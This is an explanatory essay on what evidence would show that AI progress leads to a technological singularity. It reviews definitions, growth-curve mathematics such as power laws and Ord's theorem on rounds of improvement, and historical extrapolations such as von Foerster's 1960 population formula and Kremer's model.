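# What it would take to show that AI progress leads to a technological singularity

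## What does a technological singularity mean, and when can the claim be tested?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function has no ordinary finite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Writers have applied it to technology since the 1950s, at first to technical change in general and later mostly to artificial intelligence (AI). The usual idea is that machines capable of research could help build better machines, which would be even better at research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

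The term has recently moved from futurism into company announcements. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026) quote and dispute this claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Elon Musk had posted much the same thing three days before Altman's remark. In May, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said humanity was only "in the foothills of the singularity", according to Shivam in *AI singularity explained*. It is hard to tell whether the three men disagree about the state of AI or only about what "singularity" means.

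### What the word has meant

The earliest source that later authors cite is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark is a single sentence that gives no date or cause and does not mention thinking machines.

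The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause of a technological singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

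Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea of the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the event, whether it arises in computers, in networks, through links between brains and machines, or by biological means. Without such intelligence, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity. Once it existed, the old models of the world would no longer apply. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

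The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity mainly by the speed of change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. According to Fortune (2026), he expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. He says explicitly that growth rates would stay finite and that growth would only look vertical to people without enhanced minds.

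The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the uses of "singularity" into three meanings, in a passage that Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense* reproduces. "Verticality" is a time at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of AI beyond the human level. "Unpredictability" is a time beyond which nobody can foresee anything, except perhaps what follows from physics. Kurzweil's definition fits the first meaning and Good's machine fits the second, while Vinge seems to have held all three at once.

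The different meanings of "singularity" need not all come true together. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future will still be predictable then. They also assume that superhuman researchers would not change the pace of chip development, which contradicts Good's intelligence explosion.

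### The charge of vagueness

Critics in philosophy call the singularity one of the most obscure concepts in the study of AI, because attempts to define it rely on terms that also need defining. Their objection can be put as a dilemma. A literal singularity is an infinity, which can appear in equations but probably never occurs in nature. If the term is used loosely to forecast that acceleration will continue, an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, fits the data behind that forecast equally well.

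In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten takes the term literally. Computers doubled in speed and capacity about every 18 months for some fifty years, or 33 doublings, for a gain of roughly ten billion times. Felten argued that this is exponential growth, the same kind as a bank account earning 1% interest, which doubles in about 70 years. A true singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero, and he knew of no theoretical reason to expect that.

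He added that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially, meaning at a percentage rate that keeps rising. This is the weaker part of his case. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on the post that the human population's growth rate had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano granted that such a rise cannot continue forever. He cared about whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year, because he thought most people would count that as a singularity even if growth never became infinite.

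Tyler objects to the loose reading of "singularity" because an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so no point on it is special enough to deserve the name. This counts against Kurzweil's claim that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", since the apparent knee depends on the scale of the vertical axis and moves when the scale changes. Tyler would return to Good's term, "intelligence explosion".

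Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term in the literature, of which infinite progress is the one that few, if any, authors find plausible. Sandberg regretted that the word "singularity" had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. A model whose equation reaches infinity on some date can still describe growth accurately for a while before that date, until some factor missing from the model takes over. For example, a simple formula for water circling a drain makes its speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. Nobody expects the infinite speed this gives at the centre, but the formula still works a hand's breadth away. Anyone who defends a singularity model this way needs to say where it stops working, because the dramatic part of the curve lies close to that limit.

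### What a testable claim has to contain

A claim about a singularity becomes testable once its author names a measurable quantity, the curve it will follow, the mechanism that produces the curve, the range over which the curve and mechanism hold, and a result that would refute the claim.

Testing a claim about a singularity first requires specifying the quantity to be measured. Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure can be reconstructed by assuming that the rate doubles every decade, so that ten decades give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or roughly 20,000. But nobody has a way to measure years of progress. "Intelligence" is not much easier to measure without a more precise definition. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Riemer and Peter object that humans and machines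 cannot be placed on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others.

More usable quantities come from how developers build AI systems. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are set through training. Computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust each number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a huge body of text. The longest of these training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In mathematics and coding, much recent progress has come from a further stage, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds.

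Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that the available chips can perform. Developers use it to train models, run experiments on better training methods, and operate the finished systems. Compute is an input to AI progress and is fairly easy to count, but a company could double its compute and gain little, or get much more from the same chips by improving its software. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months.

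A benchmark measures an AI system's output using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, such as the percentage solved of a few hundred programming problems. Because a percentage cannot pass 100, such a benchmark could never show an explosion, however fast the models improved. Researchers therefore also use open-ended scales. One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the time horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues caution, however, that success on benchmarks does not always translate into productive work.

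### Four curves and a jump

The next requirement is a growth curve. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1. The linear one grows by 1 every year. The exponential one doubles every year. The super-exponential one multiplies by 2 in the first year, by 3 in the second, by 4 in the third and so on. The hyperbolic one is 6 divided by the number of years left until year 6.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
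|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

Only the hyperbolic column has a finite-time singularity, a date at which the equation reaches infinity. It has the lowest value of any column for the first four years and catches up with the linear column only in year 5. Its first doubling takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into six years. The super-exponential column is far ahead in year 5 and its growth rate never stops rising, but its value is finite in every year. Fast growth today is therefore poor evidence about whether a curve has a finite-time singularity.

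A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. For example, a quantity that doubles every year might go 1, 2, 4, then jump to 400 and carry on doubling to 800 and 1,600. Its growth rate is the same before and after the jump, and it never becomes infinite. Progress can also surprise people without accelerating at all. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises in a straight line from far below the human level. Observers notice little until it crosses the fairly narrow range of human abilities, and then the change seems sudden.

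The shape of a growth curve can depend on the scale used. Time horizons that double at a steady pace grow exponentially when measured in hours and linearly when measured in doublings. In METR's series, the doubling time fell from seven months to three, so growth sped up on either scale. This could be a single change from one exponential to a faster one, or part of a continuing acceleration. Showing a continuing acceleration would require evidence that the doubling time has shortened further.

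### Two claims put to the test

Altman's statement fails the first requirement because he named no quantity, so there is no curve to check. His earlier essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", where "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The black hole image makes the claim even harder to test. Bostrom told a reporter, in comments that The Week repeats, that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the horizon while everything still seems the same. If the singularity is like that, an ordinary-looking day is no evidence against it. The essay hints at a mechanism, a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but Shivam notes that Altman distinguished this from a system that updates its own code without people.

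In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, published in July 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tests the claim against several definitions, including technology beyond human control, the merger of people with machines, and a future that nobody can foresee. He concludes that none of them fits. That is a fair response to those definitions, but the claim may hold under another. Some of his evidence, such as employers rehiring staff after cutting jobs in the name of AI, bears more on how useful AI is at work than on any of the definitions.

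Thirty years earlier, Vinge did better than either by describing what people should see if no singularity was coming. Computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. This prediction names a measurable quantity and a rough date. Good also gave a date, in a passage that Vinge quotes, where he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which refuted his timing but not the mechanism he proposed.

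Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They describe the mechanism clearly. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better systems that enlarge it further. Their main concern is the software intelligence explosion, which relies on better algorithms, data and code without additional chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes this case from explosions that also need better chip designs, and from those that need both better designs and faster chip production. Chan and colleagues are also reasonably clear about the range. They expect physical limits to end the acceleration at some point, and they reject the infinities in their own equations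 because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

The definition is still loose about what quantity to measure and what threshold it must reach. Two years of advances in eleven months would satisfy the wording with a speed-up of little more than two, while ten years of advances in one month would take a speed-up of 120. It is also unsettled what "progress" should measure. A new system may do old tasks with less computing power or do tasks that no earlier system could, and the group finds it "currently unclear" how to weigh these gains against each other. In a note, the group concedes that an exact operational definition remains future work.

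The software version could be refuted by testing a narrower condition. Economists studying recursive self-improvement call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software intelligence explosion. A testable forecast could be that, with a constant stock of chips and fully automated research, the time software takes to halve the cost of training would fall from the current 4.5 months to about two weeks. If the halving time were still four months after two years of such research, the forecast would have failed. These numbers are only an illustration, but any serious forecast needs similarly specific ones.

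There are three arguments for how AI progress could lead to a singularity. According to the scaling argument, computing power and data will keep growing, models built with more of both will keep improving, and this growth will eventually cause a singularity. The precision argument is that error rates are falling, and because a long task can fail at any step, AI systems might complete tasks of unlimited length if errors become rare enough. The feedback argument is a modern form of Good's loop, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Only the feedback argument includes a reason for the growth rate itself to rise, so the other two need an additional premise to provide one.

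## What kind of growth reaches infinity in a finite time?

The feedback argument needs an equation that ties the speed of AI progress to the level AI has already reached. Modellers most often start from a power law:

dA/dt = kA^r

A stands for some measure of what AI systems can do, or of how cheaply they can do it, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k scales that rate. The exponent r sets the strength of the feedback, because each doubling of A multiplies the rate by 2^r. The rate stays the same if r = 0, doubles if r = 1, and quadruples if r = 2.

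### Solving the power law

For every r except 1, integrating the equation from a starting level A₀ gives

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

If r is below 1, A stays finite at every time t. For r between 0 and 1, growth is a straight line or a gentle upward curve, and the percentage growth rate falls as A gets bigger. If r is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt), whose percentage growth rate never changes. If r is above 1, the term (1−r)kt is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks until it reaches zero at

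t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

The left-hand side is then 1 divided by a positive power of A, which can be zero only if A is infinite, so the curve has a finite-time singularity at t*.

If A₀ = 1, k = 0.25 per year and r = 2, A starts growing at 25% a year, and by the formula the singularity comes after 1/0.25 = 4 years. The curve is A = 4/(4−t), so A reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. An exponential with the same starting growth rate has reached only 2.7 at four years, when A becomes infinite.

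The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little feedback this takes. In the model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), people and computers together add to the world's knowledge. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves the cases with exponents between 1 and 2. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it still occurs for any exponent above 1.

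With the starting values above, the singularity comes after 40 years if the exponent is 1.1 and after 400 years if it is 1.01. After 20 years, the curve with exponent 1.01 has reached about 169, while the plain exponential, which has no singularity, has reached 148. Measures of AI capability are too rough to tell two such curves apart.

Economics supplies a reason why r might exceed 1. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on the level already reached:

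dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, the exponent on A is 1−β, which is below 1, so A grows more slowly than exponentially.

If AI systems do the research and A measures their efficiency, the amount of research labour is the available computing power multiplied by A. This puts a second A into the equation and raises the exponent to 1 + λ − β. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.4, for example, automation would raise the exponent from 0.6 to 1.2. The condition for a singularity is that λ exceeds β. Studies that estimate the returns to AI research usually write the ratio λ/β as r, so the condition becomes r > 1. Ord points out that this model describes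 an explosion of cheap AI labour and leaves out gains in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems doing the research could also work on making their successors smarter.

### The general condition

Progress need not follow a power law. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral

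t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity on that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. In the worked case, the integral of 4/A² from 1 to infinity is 4, which matches the formula. For the exponential with the same starting rate, the integral of 4/A is infinite, because every doubling takes 2.8 years and reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings.

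Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same condition to try to rule out a singularity. They cap the speed of improvement at the product of two factors, one that depends on the AI system's capability and one that depends on the power, cooling, memory and data bandwidth of the facility that runs it. If the facility factor is bounded and the capability factor does not meet the blow-up condition, there can be no singularity.

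The theorem is correct, but limiting power does less to rule out a singularity than the paper's summary suggests. If the power supply is constant and the capability factor is the square of capability, the cap is the power law with r = 2, which allows a singularity. A limit on electricity therefore guarantees that there will be no singularity only if we already know that better systems do not extract disproportionately more progress from each unit of power, which is the point in dispute.

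Another difficulty is that their capability scale has a maximum, because it measures how close a system's errors are to an irreducible minimum. Capability therefore cannot go to infinity on this scale under any equation. The only singularity possible is the other kind their definition allows, an infinite speed of improvement at a finite level of capability.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

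In the power law, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Other equations break this link. The standard example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. The logarithm of A grows in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2.7, A reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and 5 × 10²³ after four. But the blow-up integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also grows without limit as A grows, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

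A small change to the equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec tried a nearly identical equation, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), and found the same double exponential. When he squared the factor containing the logarithm, A again reached infinity, at t = 1.

Kurzweil preferred a form like A log A because he found infinite knowledge hard to believe. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, he justified this form by arguing that a network's value is the number of users times the value to each user, which rises with the logarithm of the number of users. Ord gives a version for AI research, in which each AI researcher gets slightly more done when there are more colleagues to learn from. He concedes that duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow range. Sandberg also questioned an earlier model of Kurzweil's, which avoided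 a singularity by assuming that resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge. If those resources grew with even a small positive power of knowledge, the model would produce a singularity.

Rising growth rates are weak evidence of a singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued for a year, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value, but it would remain finite however long the pattern continued.

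### Improvement in rounds

All these equations assume that each improvement immediately speeds up further progress. In practice, an AI system has to help build its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and it affects the mathematics more than the size of the gains does.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each round takes one year and adds A² to A. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. From the same starting point, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version grows faster every year but is still finite after any number of years, so it has no singularity. The same holds whenever rounds have a minimum length. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into 52 weeks, and 52 finite gains add up to a finite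 number, however large each gain is.

Ord gets the same result when progress is continuous instead of in discrete steps, using an equation in which the current speed of progress depends on the level of A a fixed time ago. During any period as long as that delay, growth depends only on levels of A reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so A cannot become infinite during that period, and the same argument applies to each later period.

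A singularity requires rounds that shrink towards zero, and shrink fast enough. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Growth in rounds has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to infinity.

If the round lengths have a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish before a certain date. If the gains also add up to infinity, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds, and so before that date. Both conditions are necessary. If the round lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and they can only produce a finite A. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many rounds.

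Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the rounds last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. The lengths add up to about 101 years and the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

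Knowing whether growth has a singularity, however, does little to predict what people would live through, because a singularity is a property of the whole infinite curve. Growth without one can be far more dramatic on any timescale that matters. Starting from 1, the process without a singularity produces a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The process with one has added only about 460 to A when one year remains before the singularity, and it needs some 10^200 rounds to get that far.

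### What a minimum round length changes

The early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out one of the first models of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that a community of artificial computer scientists as large as the human one would cut the halving time to two years. Spending on more machines would keep shortening it. His equations reached infinity after roughly 4½, 11 or 21½ years, depending on spending. Cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long.

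Solomonoff's model is continuous, but Ord retells the idea in rounds. AI systems work on making computers faster, and they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. The table compares this with a steady doubling every two years, and with a version in which no round can take less than three months.

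| Year | Every round takes 2 years | Rounds halve without limit | Rounds halve, but never below 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | no finite value | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | no finite value | 8,192 |

With this minimum round length, speed grows exponentially, 16-fold a year, instead of reaching a singularity. A shorter minimum would allow much faster growth. If rounds could shrink to one day, speed would have risen about a thousandfold shortly before the end of year 4, and it would then double daily. A year of daily doubling would multiply it by a number with 110 digits. The theorem rules out infinite speed in a finite time in both cases, but with one-day rounds some other limit would have to stop the growth.

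Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and developing a better method for a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects the gains from these quick redesigns to run out soon unless the model itself also improves. This is a judgement about engineering, which the theorem cannot settle, and it leaves open how far developers could shorten real training runs.

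Doubling time depends on both the generation time and how much each round achieves. In the example that adds A² every year, the doubling time falls from twelve months in the first year to about one month in the fifth, while the generation time stays at a year. The doubling time in METR's series could be shortening because of larger gains per round, faster rounds or both. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

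### Why modellers expect a plateau

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite on a particular date, and Solomonoff certainly did not. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He doubted his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had held only because engineers kept replacing old technologies with new ones. He expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years, rather than infinitely.

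Some economists go further and reject any equation that contains a singularity. In a paper Sandberg discusses, Hakenes and Irmen required that knowledge never become infinite within a finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. A power law with r above 1 fails the first requirement and one with r below 1 fails the second, so only the exponential meets both. But an equation with a singularity can still be useful, as Sandberg's example of draining water showed. The curve 4/(4−t) reaches 1,460 one day before its singularity, so even if it failed on that day, it would have correctly described more than a thousandfold rise.

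A ceiling on A could make such a curve fail, and Ord lists six kinds. Intelligence itself may have limits, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead. A given stock of resources may support only so much intelligence, and the solar system has only one star. Silicon chips may reach their limit well below what physics permits, and neural networks may reach theirs well below what the best possible algorithm could do with the same chips. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. Finally, the AI system that starts the process may have flaws that stall the process before any of these limits matter. An explosion could therefore end far short of the near-omniscient machine that some discussions assume, and two explosions could end at different levels.

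The usual way to model a ceiling is to subtract a term that is negligible at first and dominant later. The logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, does this for exponential growth. When A is a hundredth of the ceiling K, growth is 1% slower than the pure exponential. At half the ceiling it is 50% slower, and at K it stops. Ord applies the same method to super-exponential growth.

Growth can also end in collapse instead of flattening smoothly. In a model of cities that Sandberg describes, wealth and innovation rise faster than population, which gives an exponent above 1 and a mathematical singularity. The predicted outcome, however, is that the city runs short of resources first and then collapses, unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each cycle of growth is shorter than the last, so the innovations must come faster and faster. A minimum time for producing an innovation would also break this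 pattern.

Ord combines his limits into a sequence of phases. At first people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, making this the only super-exponential phase. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Later A nears its ceiling and levels off. Some measures have no such ceiling and could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between errors becomes infinite when a system stops making them.

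The fast exponential phase assumes that every round improves A by the same proportion, which Ord finds plausible but does not derive. If each round added a fixed amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. If the proportion kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential until the ceiling. Measurements over a limited range cannot show which of these will happen, because slow growth at one level can be followed by faster growth at another.

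In an interview recorded in July 2026 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he does not conclude that it is safe. If it only made AI research ten times faster and didn't change the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A company three months behind the leader would trail by two and a half years of progress at that old pace. Safety research and public debate might not speed up to match, and even a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

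## Does past growth point to a singularity?

For most of history, world population and world output grew at rising percentage rates. Several authors have extrapolated this growth to predict a date for a singularity. The most precise prediction was Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

The date comes from an article that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in the journal *Science* in November 1960. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster's team argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming whatever holds it back. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. Fitting this assumption to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave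 them

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

The predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. He had also trained as a stage magician. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found it hard to tell how seriously he meant the article, because he defended it in print, apparently in earnest, and then never wrote about population again.

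The table compares the formula with later population estimates. The estimates up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last is from the United Nations.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
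| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

From 1800 to 1990 the formula stays within 12% of Kremer's estimates. For the year 1 it is 44% too low, so its fit to ancient times depends heavily on whose estimates one uses. Its forecast for the three decades after 1960 was successful. Through the 1970s and 1980s it did better than most demographers, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts that the demographer Harold Dorn had predicted in 1962 that the article would prove unreliable in record time.

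Sources disagree about when the formula failed. SciTechDaily puts the break around 1993, while Sandberg says that population has not fitted the curve since 1970. The two dates probably reflect different measures. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula required about 1.6%, and by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when it required about 2.4%. The growth rate had therefore dropped below the curve by the 1980s. Because population had earlier grown faster than the formula required, the total stayed above the curve for some years, and anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the failure more than a decade late.

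Population growth had peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). The arrival of the predicted date added almost nothing to the evidence. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day, but the formula would have required more than 30 billion even if the singularity were 5.5 years later, at the far end of the margin of error.

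Human biology would have stopped population from following the curve in any case. Demographers pointed out at the time that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The practical limit is much longer, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would take radical changes in fertility. The formula's doubling time fell to 20 years in 1987 and to 10 years in 2007. This is the same obstacle as Ord's minimum generation time, but for human generations.

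### Kremer's loop

Von Foerster's team assumed that growth rates rise with population but had no economic model of why, which the economist Michael Kremer later supplied. He assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. An invention also costs the same to make however many people use it, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. He combined this with Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. If land accounts for a third of output, for example, technology that is 10% better can support about 33% more people at that income.

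Under these two assumptions, more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This is the case r = 2 in the power law dA/dt = kA^r.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods since one million BC. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. The early population figures are partly guesswork, but random errors in them should have hidden this pattern, because an undercount makes a population look smaller and its subsequent growth look faster. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change.

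Kremer also considered whether technology might have sped itself up without needing more people. To match the population record, its growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. His evidence therefore supports acceleration through a growing number of inventors and gives little support to the idea that knowledge accelerates by itself.

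The loop weakened because populations take time to grow. As technology improved faster, population growth could no longer keep up, and income per person began to rise. People had more surviving children as they escaped extreme poverty, but above a certain income they had fewer. Kremer's full model therefore predicts that population growth will eventually slow without famine or environmental collapse.

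The demographer Dean Spears gave Popular Science a different reason to think the acceleration had to end. Population grew mainly because sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, and death rates can fall only so far. This seems compatible with Kremer's account, since these are all ideas that supported more people. But it means part of the fast growth in his data came from a gain that could happen only once.

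### From population to output

Population is a poor measure of progress once families choose to have fewer children, so later authors used world output instead. In 2020, David Roodman fitted a super-exponential curve to world output. His model includes random shocks, such as wars and plagues, that affect later growth. It therefore gives a range of dates for when output would become infinite, with a median of 2047.

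Including the shocks matters because almost any curve can appear to fit if a modeller simply draws a smooth line through the data and treats every gap between them as error. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one of the modellers objected that even an S-curve or the Manhattan skyline would fit if nobody had to specify how the errors behave. He also admitted that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may add little to verbal argument.

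More data would not necessarily let us predict the date of a singularity precisely. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a model of software progress in which improvements arrive at random, but faster as software gets better. Even for an observer who knew every parameter of the model, the error in the predicted date would remain the same fraction of the expected wait. If the error were 10 years when the expected wait was 20 years, it would be one year when the expected wait was two.

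In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the same kind of history without a singularity. He divided two million years of world output into three eras of roughly exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Sandberg notes that a hyperbola fitted these data less well.

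In Hanson's version, output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, and growth in each new era was more than a hundred times faster than in the last. If another transition resembles the earlier two, it could come within a century and bring a doubling time measured in days. The growth rate would jump, but output would remain finite. Hanson calls the evidence weak, which seems right, because three eras provide only two transitions.

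Both readings depend on estimates of past output, which nobody recorded at the time. Hanson (2000) takes its output figures for much of the past from the economic historian Brad De Long, who found that population growth and output per person moved together between about 1850 and 1950. De Long used this relation to estimate earlier output from population. The agreement between the population and output curves is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because output was partly calculated from population.

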